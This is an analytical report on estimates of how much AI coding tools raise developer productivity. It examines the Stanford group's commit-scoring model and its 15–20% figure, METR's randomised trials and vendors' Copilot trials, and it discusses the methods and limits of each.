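# The Stanford estimate of how much AI raises software developers' productivity

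## How the Stanford group measures developers' output

In 2025 a Stanford University research group estimated that AI coding tools raise software developers' output by about 15–20% on average. The group scored companies' code histories with a machine-learning model trained to imitate expert reviewers, as Yegor Denisov-Blanch explained in *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?* (2025).

The companies keep their code in Git, a program that stores every version of a project. A developer who fixes a broken login button saves the fix as a commit, a set of changes recorded with its author and time. The developer then usually opens a pull request (PR), a proposal to merge the commit into the shared code, and a colleague reads it.

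Greenfield work is work on a new project with little or no existing code, such as a first prototype of a booking app. Adding a refund option to a ten-year-old payment system is brownfield work, because the developer has to fit the change to existing code, with its dependencies and conventions. If the refund option fails and the developer rewrites it a few days later, the Stanford group counts the change as rework, a form of waste, because the code was written recently. It counts changes to older code as refactoring, which may or may not be wasteful. The gross gain is the rise in output before subtracting rework. The net gain is what remains afterwards, and the group's 15–20% estimate is a net gain.

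Measuring a team's output does not show how much of it AI caused. In a randomised trial, chance decides which people or tasks get the AI tool. For example, a manager might toss a coin for each bug report and allow AI only on heads. Over enough reports, a consistent difference in repair time must come from the tool. METR, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial in 2025. Companies seldom assign software at random, so researchers who work from company records often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change over the same period among similar non-adopters. If output rises 12% in teams that adopted AI and 5% in similar teams that did not, the estimated effect is 7 percentage points. This estimate is right only if output in both groups would have changed by the same percentage without AI.

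### The data

Denisov-Blanch described a dataset of more than 100,000 engineers at over 600 companies, with tens of millions of commits and billions of lines of code. The Stanford Software Engineering Productivity Research Group later raised the count on its portal to more than 120,000 engineers. Most of the code is private. The private share was 80% when the dataset was half its later size, according to *Ongoing Research on Software Engineering Productivity* (Obstbaum and Denisov-Blanch, 2024). The group prefers private code because people may work on a public project only on occasional weekends, whereas a company's private repositories hold most of what its teams write.

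Each company that joins shares its Git history, which goes back years before it signed up. The group can therefore compare the months before and after the company adopted AI without having planned an experiment. For its work on AI, the group also asks companies to connect usage records from tools such as Copilot or Cursor, according to its page *Impact of AI on Engineering Productivity*. These records show whether developers used a tool, which a licence alone does not prove.

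All of these companies volunteered. The group found early participants by inviting businesses on LinkedIn. It accepts only organisations with at least 50 engineers and offers them reports on their own teams in return. Firms that agree to this are probably keener on measurement than most, and small firms are missing. Not every result uses the whole dataset, and the breakdown of AI's effect by type of work covers 136 teams at 27 companies. Simon Obstbaum, a former chief technology officer who works on the project, told Jason Swett in the interview *Ghost Engineers with Yegor Denisov-Blanch and Simon Obstbaum* that he thought the strongest argument against it was that many things change at once in an engineering organisation and it is hard to isolate any of them. He hopes that a larger sample helps. A larger sample reduces noise, but if companies tend to reorganise their teams in the same month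 that they buy AI tools, adding more such companies will not separate the two effects.

### Why the group does not count commits or ask developers

Most studies of coding tools count something that Git or a project tracker already records, such as commits or pull requests (PRs). These vary widely in size. A one-line fix and a week of difficult design work can each be a single PR, and a team that learns its managers count PRs can split its work into smaller pieces. AI can distort the count further, because a developer may commit faulty code written by a tool and then commit a repair, which adds two commits for work that one correct commit would have done.

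Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *How to Quantify AI ROI in Software Engineering*, gave the example of a 350-person team whose PRs rose by 14% in the four months after it adopted AI. Its effective output, the group's own measure of work delivered without rework, hardly moved. (That comparison can only persuade someone who already trusts the group's measure.)

Obstbaum and Denisov-Blanch also reject the other common measures. Counting lines of code rewards padding. Story points, the scores teams give tasks according to expected effort, mean different things in different teams and are easy to inflate. How often a team releases software depends heavily on what it makes. Their slides contrast a phone-app team that ships two large releases a quarter with a web team that ships a small one every day. The web team gets the better rating while delivering less than half as much code.

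Asking developers to rate their own productivity is easier than measuring their output, and the group tested this method on 43 engineers. Each rated their productivity over the past year relative to the global average, on a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The group then compared the ratings with the output it had measured for the same people over the same year. The correlation was 0.17, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and the typical error was about 30 percentile points. Only one in three engineers placed themselves within a quartile of their measured position. Denisov-Blanch compared the method to flipping a coin, which was not much of an exaggeration, since two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 100 differ by 33 on average.

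The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Its conclusion depends on the model's score being right, and a low correlation could equally mean that the model misses part of what the engineers do. Also, hardly anyone knows how productive the average programmer in the world is. A developer could guess that badly and still notice whether a new tool saves an hour a day, but the survey did not ask about time saved.

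### The expert-panel model

The group starts from the idea that a company with an unlimited budget would have 10–15 experienced engineers independently judge how long each commit would take, how complex it is and how easy it would be to maintain. Denisov-Blanch, Ciobanu and colleagues (2024) published the version of this exercise that the method is based on in *Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews*. Ten raters answered seven questions about each commit. Two asked how many hours the rater would need just to write the code, and how many to implement it from end to end, including debugging and testing. The raters chose from 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on up to 89 hours, with each option roughly 60% larger than the last. The other questions covered the author's level of experience, the difficulty of the problem, how maintainable the commit was and (twice, against different standards)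 how well structured it was.

The group then trains a program to reproduce the raters' answers. The program measures features of the changed code, such as changes to classes and methods, how deeply the logic is nested, how strongly parts of the code depend on one another, which outside libraries the code calls, and how many lines the author added, modified or deleted. A random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, learns how these measurements relate to the raters' answers. It then applies the same weights to every commit, so the same code always gets the same score, and scoring takes less than a second. The 2024 paper has 4,900 evaluations, but by late 2025 Denisov-Blanch was describing a model trained on labels from "millions" of them.

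Every commit carries an author and a timestamp, so the group can then sum the scores by team and by month. It divides each month's total into added functionality, removed functionality, refactoring and rework. Code counts as reworked if somebody changes it again within three weeks, according to Stefanija Tenekedjieva Haans (2025) in *What Stanford's study of 100,000 developers reveals about AI's real impact*.

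If a team produces 1,000 units in a month and 150 of them are rework, its effective output is 850. If the total rises to 1,300 after the team adopts AI, but rework rises to 350, its effective output is 950. The gross gain is 30% and the net gain is about 12%. The net gain depends heavily on the cut-off for what counts as rework. By this definition, a developer who ships a rough version, hears from users and improves it two weeks later has done rework, though many good teams work this way on purpose.

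### How closely the model matches the experts

The 2024 paper is the group's only published test of the model against human raters; the other three publications on its portal don't include one. The group looked at how many lines a typical commit contains, using 1.73 million commits from 108 organisations, and then picked 70 Java commits by 18 developers with the same spread of sizes. It picked five private commits for each public one. The ten raters had between 11 and 24 years of experience. Seven held management titles, from manager to vice president, and three were senior engineers.

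| What the raters judged | Agreement among raters | Correlation between model and average rater |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to write the code | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Hours to implement it end to end | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Difficulty of the problem | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Author's experience | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Maintainability | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Structure, against the other commits | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Structure, against the best code the rater has seen | 0.51 | 0.72 |

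The group quotes the figures for time, which are high. The figures for maintainability are poor. The raters agreed only moderately about it, and the model predicted their average rating badly, as the authors acknowledge. A measure of output based on time and difficulty is therefore better supported than the separate quality score that the group also reports for its companies. *Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews* does not explain how the seven predicted answers are combined into a single output score.

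The agreement column gives an intraclass correlation for the average of all ten raters, which is more reliable than a single rater's score. If one rater has reliability ρ, the average of k raters has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). With k = 10 and the reported value of 0.82, ρ is about 0.31. So a second panel of ten would probably give much the same average, but any two engineers in it might disagree widely about a given commit. Denisov-Blanch has told audiences that one expert agrees with another, but his numbers support that for panels and not really for individuals.

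A bigger weakness is that the paper's test doesn't show how well the model scores commits outside its training data, although the group uses it to score millions of them. The test was leave-one-out cross-validation, in which the model trains on everything except one item and then has to predict that item. Each time, the item left out was a rater, so all 70 commits stayed in the training data with the other nine raters' answers attached. The test therefore shows that the model can reproduce expert opinion about commits it was trained on. Holding back commits instead of raters would have directly tested how it handles new ones. In the slides for a later talk, *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?*, Denisov-Blanch reported correlations above 0.85 and "significant improvements" since the paper, but gave no details of the test behind them.

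### A competitor's objections

BlueOptima, which sells a rival measure called Coding Effort, published a long critique in December 2024, *Review of “Predicting Expert Evaluations of Software Code Reviews”*. It makes three objections that deserve an answer. The first is that 70 commits cannot represent 1.73 million, since real commits range from a single line to more than 100,000. The second is that the hours are guesses by people who read the code afterwards, and nobody compared them with recorded working time. The third is that the paper names broad families of code measurements without listing the exact ones or explaining how the model combines them, so outsiders cannot rebuild it. BlueOptima also objects, fairly, that the validation covers only Java. The group now offers its scores for more than 30 languages and frameworks, and in September 2024 it still listed validation across languages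 as ongoing work. Another complaint is about sorting commits into four "automation levels", which the paper does not do.

The group has publicly answered some of this. Denisov-Blanch says that panels agree with one another and that anyone who doubts a score can assemble a new panel and compare. This check guards against a model that imitates experts badly, but not against experts who misjudge how long code takes to write, because a new panel would share the mistake. The closest thing to a reply on that point is Tenekedjieva Haans's report that the panels' estimates tracked actual completion time in sandboxed experiments. She gives no figures, and she writes for Proxify, a staffing company that works with P10Y.

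Denisov-Blanch co-founded P10Y to commercialise related measurement techniques, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer's profile *Yegor Denisov-Blanch*. He has criticised studies by vendors of coding tools for their conflict of interest, but he has a different one himself, because P10Y gains when companies believe in the measure, whether or not AI helps them. BlueOptima, which has complained about secrecy, shows its own methods only to paying customers.

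For an estimate of AI's effect, the accuracy of the hours matters less than BlueOptima suggests. If the model put every commit at twice its true effort, a 15% rise would still appear as 15%. The estimate would be wrong, however, if the model's error changed when developers started using AI. Coding tools can easily produce long, repetitive code, and the number of added lines is one of the model's inputs. If the model assigns such code more hours than an expert would, it overstates the gain. Tenekedjieva Haans calls the method neutral because it judges the finished code no matter who or what wrote it, but that does not rule out this error. The 2024 paper has no separate test on AI-written commits, and such a test would probably strengthen the 15–20% estimate more than adding another hundred thousand engineers to the sample.

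### What a code history leaves out

Obstbaum told Swett that productivity has no agreed definition, so the group measures output. Its working hypothesis is that everything an engineer does shows up in the code in some way. That seems right for some work, such as good architecture, which should lead to faster progress and fewer repairs later. But the credit goes to whoever makes the later commits. An engineer who spends a week on a design, reviews colleagues' PRs or trains a newcomer has little output recorded under their own name for that work.

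This matters most for judgements about individuals. In late 2024 the group drew wide attention with the finding that about 9.5% of some 50,000 engineers were "ghost engineers", who are paid but do almost no work. According to AI Engineer's profile, the figure is specific to the method and the sample. A method based only on code will label some engineers as ghosts because they mostly do other work.

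Leaving out code review distorts team totals less than individual scores, because one member's reviewing helps another member's commits. Team totals can still mislead about AI's effect on productivity if the tools shift work from writing code to reading it. A team that writes code faster and then spends the saved hours checking it shows higher output at first, and the score doesn't count the extra reviewing.

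The Stanford measure deliberately leaves out business value. Swett described a client's planned feature that might have cost $30,000 to $50,000. He had suggested first trying something that would take an hour or two and no code. If he was right, that suggestion was the most valuable engineering decision of the month, but it would score zero. Obstbaum's answer is that engineers should not lose marks because the business asked for the wrong thing, and that companies should measure both output and outcomes. Denisov-Blanch adds the practical reason that revenue also depends on the sales team, the wider economy and the product strategy, which together obscure the effect of an AI tool. He accepts that a gain in output is therefore worth money only where engineering is the bottleneck and the extra capacity is used for something customers want.

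## The estimates by task complexity, codebase and language

AI tools at first appear to raise output by 30–40% on the Stanford group's measure. About half of that rise is rework, and subtracting it leaves the headline figure of 15–20%. Denisov-Blanch gave both numbers in his 2025 talk as averages across all industries, and described the chart summarizing them as one "with many discrepancies".

Before giving the estimates, he described a pilot at one company where about 120 developers began using AI in September. Total output rose in the following months, and so did rework. He said that such developers feel faster because they push more code, but he put the real gain in this pilot, too, at 15–20%.

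The three-week cut-off for rework can change the net figure substantially. With a gross gain of 35% and a net gain of 17.5%, for example, the true net gain would be about 26% if half of the rework separating them were planned second drafts. Bugs that surface after a month make the net figure too high, because the group counts their repair as refactoring and doesn't subtract it.

*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) provides some independent evidence that rework rises. It compared open-source projects that adopted GitHub Copilot with projects that did not, and found more rework and maintenance among the adopters, including in a matched sample of 2,510 repositories. Public projects differ from company teams, so this supports the direction of the Stanford finding more than its size.

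### Simple and complex work, new and old code

The average hides large differences between kinds of work. For 136 teams at 27 companies, with data up to the first quarter of 2025, Denisov-Blanch reported these gains:

| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Greenfield | 30–40% | 10–15% |
| Brownfield | 15–20% | 0–10% |

He did not say whether these are gross or net gains. They are probably net, because the gross figure is 30–40% and only one of the four cells reaches 30%, so no realistic mix of work could average that much.

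The ranges changed slightly between presentations. On a slide from September 2025, Denisov-Blanch gave simple greenfield work as 30–35% in the heading and 35–40% in the chart, and complex brownfield work as 5–10% in the heading and 0–10% in the chart. Tenekedjieva Haans repeated the heading's figures, while the software consultancy INNOQ (2026) repeated the chart's. The five-point differences hardly matter here, but they mean that the ranges are rounded descriptions, not confidence intervals. Denisov-Blanch calls them "orientative guidelines" and limits them to company settings. He expects much larger gains for personal projects built from scratch.

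Individual teams also fall well outside the ranges. The distributions in the Denisov-Blanch talk start at −20%, and losses were more likely on complex tasks. Denisov-Blanch said the causes were "still not super clear to us". Tenekedjieva Haans is more confident, and attributes the losses to extra rework and debugging on complex brownfield tasks. Her explanation is plausible, but she offers no separate evidence for it.

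A company can estimate its average gain from the midpoint of each cell in the table: 35% for simple greenfield work, 12.5% for complex greenfield, 17.5% for simple brownfield and 5% for complex brownfield. The estimate is the sum of these figures, each multiplied by that kind of work's share of the company's output before AI. The shares below are invented.

| | Greenfield, simple | Greenfield, complex | Brownfield, simple | Brownfield, complex | Average gain |
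|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young company | 40% | 20% | 30% | 10% | about 22% |
| Old company | 5% | 5% | 40% | 50% | about 12% |

The young company gains almost twice as much from the same tools, even though they have the same effect on each kind of task at both companies. Its advantage would also shrink over time even if the tools didn't change, because greenfield projects become brownfield work after a few years.

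If the four kinds of work are weighted equally, the average gain is 17.5%, the middle of the headline range of 15–20%. But Denisov-Blanch says in the same talk that most software engineering isn't greenfield. If 80% of a company's work is brownfield, and half the tasks in both old and new projects are simple, the average gain is about 14%. He did not give the shares in his sample, so it is unclear whether 15–20% describes a typical company or one with an unusual amount of new code.

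### Popular and rare programming languages

In popular languages such as Python and Java, Denisov-Blanch reported gains of 20–25% on simple tasks and 10–15% on complex ones. In the less popular languages COBOL, Haskell and Elixir, simple tasks gained 0–5%, and complex tasks ranged from a 5% loss to a 5% gain. The usual explanation is that AI models learned from much less code in these languages. He added that developers soon stop using a tool that helps only two times out of five, so part of the near-zero result may come from teams that had the tool but stopped using it. He guessed that such languages account for at most 5 or 10% of the world's development work, so they would barely affect the overall average.

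The figures for rare languages are the least reliable in the set. The Stanford Software Engineering Productivity Research Group lists the languages its model supports, and COBOL, Haskell and Elixir are not among them. The list may be incomplete, but nobody has explained how the model scored Haskell. In addition, most COBOL runs in old systems at banks and insurers, so comparing COBOL with Python partly means comparing brownfield with greenfield work.

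INNOQ tried to fill this gap by averaging the language figures with those for old and new projects. It called the worst combination, a rare language in an old codebase, "AI Hell". INNOQ rightly presents this as a thought experiment, because averaging can't produce the missing number. If a rare language and an old codebase each make AI less useful, the gain with both should be lower than with either alone, but an average falls between the two. The 136 teams came from 27 companies and the group scored their code, but INNOQ wrote that they came from 27 countries and answered a survey.

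### The size of the codebase

Denisov-Blanch also showed a curve in which the gain from AI falls steeply as a codebase grows from 1,000 to 10 million lines. He called it illustrative and "less empirically proven", so it is a hypothesis rather than a measurement. He gave three reasons to expect this decline: models can use only a limited amount of text at once, irrelevant code makes their output worse, and large codebases contain more dependencies and business-specific rules.

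He cited a benchmark called NoLiMa as evidence for the limit on text, and wrongly told the audience that it measures "coding tasks". NoLiMa tests whether a model can find a fact in a long text and connect it to a question that uses hardly any of the same words. For instance, the text might mention that Anna lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question might be which character has been to Paris. The score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from about 90% to 50% as the text grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), although the model could accept two million. That is a reason to doubt advertised limits, but it is weak evidence of how well the model could fix a bug in a large program.

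Newer models have replaced all the ones he showed. In September 2026 Simon Willison reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's own retrieval test with texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% with texts of up to a million. That test differs from NoLiMa, and finding a passage is easier than understanding a system, but the NoLiMa scores no longer support a claim about current tools. The argument about dependencies and business rules doesn't rely on those scores and may well be right.

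### Later comparisons between teams

Later in 2025 Denisov-Blanch presented a comparison with a control group. The Stanford researchers matched 46 teams that used AI with 46 similar teams that did not, and estimated the net gain every quarter. The median was about 10% in July 2025. (Tenekedjieva Haans describes 46 teams in total, about half of them using AI, but the talk is the better source.) The slides mention difference-in-differences and a covariate balance below 0.25. The balance figure presumably means that the two sets of teams differed by less than a quarter of a standard deviation on each characteristic used for matching, though the slides don't list the characteristics. This is a common but lenient standard.

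A median of 10% can be consistent with an average of 15–20%, since a few teams with very large gains raise an average much more than a median. The samples also differed, and a control group removes growth that would have happened without AI. In an interview for Aviator's *AI and Developer Productivity* (2026), Denisov-Blanch put the median at 10–15%. He said teams that use AI well gain 20–30%, while some others gain nothing or become less productive. The group's 15–20% estimate is therefore slightly out of date.

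The spread between teams grew much faster than the median. According to Denisov-Blanch, the gap between the upper and lower quartiles grew from 4.8 percentage points in April 2023 to 19 by July 2025. If the quartiles lay evenly around the median of 10%, about a quarter of the AI-using teams gained almost nothing or lost output.

He suggests that good early adopters compound their gains while others fall behind, and he extended the trend to a tenfold gap on a slide marked "Illustrative & Not Scientific". But a widening gap would appear even if AI had no effect, because teams that start from a common baseline drift apart as people leave and projects change. He did not report the spread among the 46 teams without AI, which would help to settle this. It would also help to know whether the same teams stayed at the top from one quarter to the next.

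The group then looked at what separates the better teams. Denisov-Blanch said that the number of tokens each engineer used per month had a correlation of only about 0.20 with the productivity gain, and that teams at around 10 million tokens per engineer did worse than teams that used somewhat fewer. A correlation of 0.20 is equivalent to an R² of 0.04, so token use accounts for about 4% of the variation between teams. An experimental index of "environment cleanliness", which combines tests, types, documentation, modularity and code quality, had an R² of 0.40 and so accounts for 40% of the variation.

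If these charts cover the same 46 AI-using teams, the token correlation is indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.46. The cleanliness correlation of 0.63 would still differ from zero, with an interval from about 0.42 to 0.78. Denisov-Blanch concludes that companies should clean up their code to gain more from AI. That may be good advice, but the correlation doesn't show that cleaner code causes larger gains. Well-run teams probably keep tidier code and also learn new tools faster. New projects tend to be tidier too, so the index may partly reflect whether the work is greenfield or brownfield.

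### The 350-person team

The group's most detailed case is the 350-person team whose PRs rose by 14%. The team adopted AI in May 2025, and the group compared the four months before with the four months after. Effective output rose by 1%, from 5,726 to 5,791 units. Rework grew to 2.6 times its earlier level. The code-quality score fell by 9% and its variance increased 3.6-fold, Denisov-Blanch reported.

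The rework figure is the most worrying of these because it means that much of the additional code did not last. The quality figure deserves less weight because it is a maintainability score, and the model predicts maintainability badly.

This comparison has no control group, and the time of year may have affected it. The months before adoption fell in winter and spring, and the months after included the summer, when many people take holidays. Denisov-Blanch also said in the Aviator interview that many developers slow down for their first 30, 60 or even 100 hours with AI, and a four-month window includes that period. He told the company to find out what it was doing wrong rather than give up on AI.

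### The sample and the missing paper

The four cells are based on 136 teams at 27 companies, about five teams per company, though people often cite them with the number of engineers in the whole dataset. CAST, a company that sells software-analysis tools, introduces the results as an analysis of commits from more than 100,000 engineers. Teams in the same company share managers, tools and rules about AI, so they are not independent observations. If their gains had a correlation of 0.3 (an invented but reasonable figure), the 136 teams would provide about as much information as 61 unrelated teams. Denisov-Blanch called the sample "pretty representative". It is large for a study of this kind, but the companies volunteered, and representativeness depends more on which companies joined than on the size of the sample.

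He has acknowledged part of this problem. He told Aviator, when discussing ghost engineers, that sampling bias was likely because companies that work with the group are often already worried about productivity. The estimates of AI's effect come from the same companies. Teams there, or their managers, usually chose when to adopt AI, and a team that volunteers early may be more skilled or may have just started a project that suits AI. Matching and difference-in-differences can remove stable differences between teams, but not the effect of such a project.

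Denisov-Blanch does not explain in either talk how the group sorted the work. If it sorted individual commits, a rise in simple greenfield output could mean that developers got faster at such work or that they spent more time on it, and Git does not record the hours spent on each task. If it sorted whole teams by their main kind of work, the cells compare different teams, and a team that builds a new product may differ from one that maintains a payment system in its staff and management as well as in how much AI helps it.

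The order of the gains is easier to believe than the percentages. An error that inflated every gain equally would not change the order, and it makes sense that a tool helps most where there is little existing code to understand. But if the model scores long, repetitive AI-written code too highly, it probably exaggerates the largest gain most, because that gain is for simple greenfield tasks, where AI produces such code most readily.

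A paper on the estimates could answer many of these questions, but the Stanford Software Engineering Productivity Research Group does not appear to have published one. Its portal lists four publications: the 2024 validation, a study of how consistently language models review code, and two critiques of machine-learning research. CAST offers "the study" as a download, with a summary that repeats figures from the talks and omits how the group classified tasks.

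The closest academic work, *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), examined 441 private repositories from 27 organisations to answer a different question: whether code quality holds up better after a team adopts coding agents if the team has written shared instructions for them. It measured speed by counting commits, a practice Denisov-Blanch warns companies against. The 15–20% estimate still rests on talks and slides, without published standard errors or enough detail for another group to repeat the analysis.

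## METR's randomised trial and the vendors' claims

METR's randomised trial had a very different result from Stanford's estimate. Experienced developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects were on average ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, so this was brownfield work.

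Each developer listed real bug reports and planned features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then randomly decided, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Between February and June 2025, they completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

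The developers defined each task before random assignment, so splitting the work into more pull requests could not improve the result, as it can in studies that count commits or pull requests.

### The slowdown and METR's explanations

METR (2026) gives the trial's confidence interval as 2% to 39% more time with AI. The trial is therefore decent evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but poor evidence of how much. The calculation treats the 246 tasks as independent, so the interval probably understates how much the result could change with a different group of 16 developers.

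Tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, partly because they happened to be harder. Developers had forecast that these tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 minutes for the other tasks. After correcting for the forecasts, Becker and colleagues estimated a slowdown of 19%. They also checked the self-reported times against screen recordings. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the self-reported times.

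The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a cut of 20%. Outside experts' predictions were less accurate, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

METR examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found support for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They also knew their code very well, the repositories were large and complex, and good changes often depended on knowledge that nobody had written down. Finally, the tools were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on tasks with AI reviewing and cleaning up its output. METR calls this analysis speculative because it relies on interviews and on comparisons within small subsets of the data.

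METR says its results are consistent with AI producing large gains in small new projects or unfamiliar code, and it does not claim that AI slows down most developers. The trial left out code review and design discussions. The developers said their tasks were among the smaller ones they normally do, because METR had asked them to split anything longer than two hours.

### The 2026 update and survey

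METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. By then many open-source developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR estimated that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. It estimated a 4% cut for the new developers, with a confidence interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

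Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, and METR considers both unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30–50% held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it. A trial that loses such tasks will underestimate the benefit of AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while waiting for one, found it hard to report how long each task took.

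METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, and it treats the new estimates as likely lower bounds. The data give this view some support. If the two estimates are independent, the change from 19% more time to 18% less is about 2.3 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. But only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and they may have differed from those who didn't.

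With its experiment in trouble, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, and published the results in May 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked how much more valuable their work had become, and the medians for three versions of this question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The gains in speed and value can differ because AI makes some low-value work quick enough to be worth doing. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week and report a large gain in speed, though without AI the dashboard would not have been worth building.

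These figures are self-reported, and METR gives reasons to doubt their size. Its own staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Respondents also put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, though METR was measuring a slowdown among its trial participants around then.

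### Trials by the companies that make the tools

The best-known vendor figure is that GitHub Copilot makes developers 55.8% faster. It comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), in which Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues describe an experiment from 2022. They asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and randomly chose which of them could use Copilot. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161. "55.8% faster" therefore means 55.8% less time, with a confidence interval of 21% to 89%.

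The task suited AI unusually well. Participants wrote a small program from scratch in a popular language, for a problem with many public solutions, and they could see the 12 automatic tests their code had to pass. They also earned more for finishing sooner, with $160 for under half an hour and $20 for more than two and a half hours. About a quarter never finished, and the averages exclude them. Participants underestimated Copilot's effect, guessing that it raised productivity by 35%, so developers do not always overestimate AI as they did in METR's trial.

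In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a harder task, which was to add a logging service to unfamiliar code in ten files with 474 lines, using Google's internal systems. Half of the engineers had AI features for completing code, adapting pasted code and turning written instructions into edits. The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes the others took. After adjusting for seniority and other differences, the researchers estimated a saving of 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more. The unadjusted difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038) but the adjusted one was not (p = 0.086), so the popular figure of 21% is suggestive at best.

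The largest trials took place at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the results for 4,867 developers and found that Copilot users completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points (a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%). The paper counted each pull request as a completed task, so its estimate has the weakness that the Stanford group sees in all such counts.

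The 26% is an estimate for developers who used Copilot, but only access to the tool was randomly assigned. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks. The researchers therefore divided the difference in output between the groups by the difference in the share of developers using Copilot. For example, if a group offered Copilot completes 10% more PRs, and 40% of its members use the tool while nobody in the other group does, the estimated effect on each user is 25%. This division also magnifies the noise. The estimates were 27% at Microsoft and 18% and 54% at the other two companies, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant.

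At Microsoft, developers in junior positions completed 40% more pull requests and those in senior positions 7% more. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but it fits METR's finding that AI did little for experts. The researchers also disclosed a second trial at Accenture, which the company abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. Including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

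These trials also provide a rare check on difference-in-differences, the method behind Stanford's later comparison of teams. Cui and colleagues used it to recalculate the effect, ignoring the random assignment. It gave a gain of 8% at Microsoft, where the randomised estimate was 27%, and 53% at Accenture, where the randomised estimate was 18%. The randomised estimates are noisy, so some of the difference may be chance. Still, the method's error could apparently go in either direction, so there is no simple correction to apply to the Stanford figures.

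Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot, and its staff helped write both Copilot studies. Everyone who wrote up the Google trial works for Google, and they acknowledge the risk of evaluating their own team's tools. Random assignment limits how much a conflict of interest can bias a result, because the researchers can't choose who gets the tool. But they can still choose a task that the tool does well on, and a company can decide which trials to publish.

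### What companies report about themselves

Company statements in 2026 are weaker evidence than the trials. The Decoder reported Google's statement that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that engineers then review it. This figure measures use rather than productivity, since an engineer could let AI write three quarters of a program and lose all the saved time checking it. Google also said that engineers and agents had completed a complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. That claim is about productivity, but a single success chosen by the company doesn't show the average gain.

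Anthropic has asked its own staff how much AI helps them. According to METR, the surveys published with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and a later one was a poll of 130 people on the company's internal chat. METR suspects that the respondents overestimated their gains by counting the full time some tasks would have taken without AI, even though they took on those tasks only because AI made them quick.

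Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Because Google sells these models, this admission is more credible than a boast would be. However, it concerns the pace of AI research, which also depends on computing power and ideas, so developers may well have become faster at writing software without significantly speeding up that research.

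The following month, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). An executive's judgement in an interview is weaker evidence than the measurements in the October report.

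### Time saved and output gained

Some of these figures are changes in time and others are changes in output, so the same percentage can mean different things. If the time per task changes by a fraction s, the number of tasks finished per hour changes by 1/(1 + s) − 1. In METR's first trial, tasks took 19% longer (s = 0.19), so developers finished 16% fewer per hour. A time saving of 55.8% (s = −0.558) means 126% more tasks per hour.

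| Estimate | Time per unit of work | Output per hour | 95% interval for output |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | 19% more | 16% less | −28% to −2% |
| METR, returning developers | 18% less | 22% more | −8% to +61% |
| METR, new developers | 4% less | 4% more | −8% to +18% |
| Copilot experiment | 55.8% less | 126% more | +27% to +809% |
| Google's internal trial | 21% less | 27% more | −3% to +67% |
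| Three-company trials | 21% less | 26% more | +6% to +46% |
| Stanford, average | 13–17% less | 15–20% more | none published |
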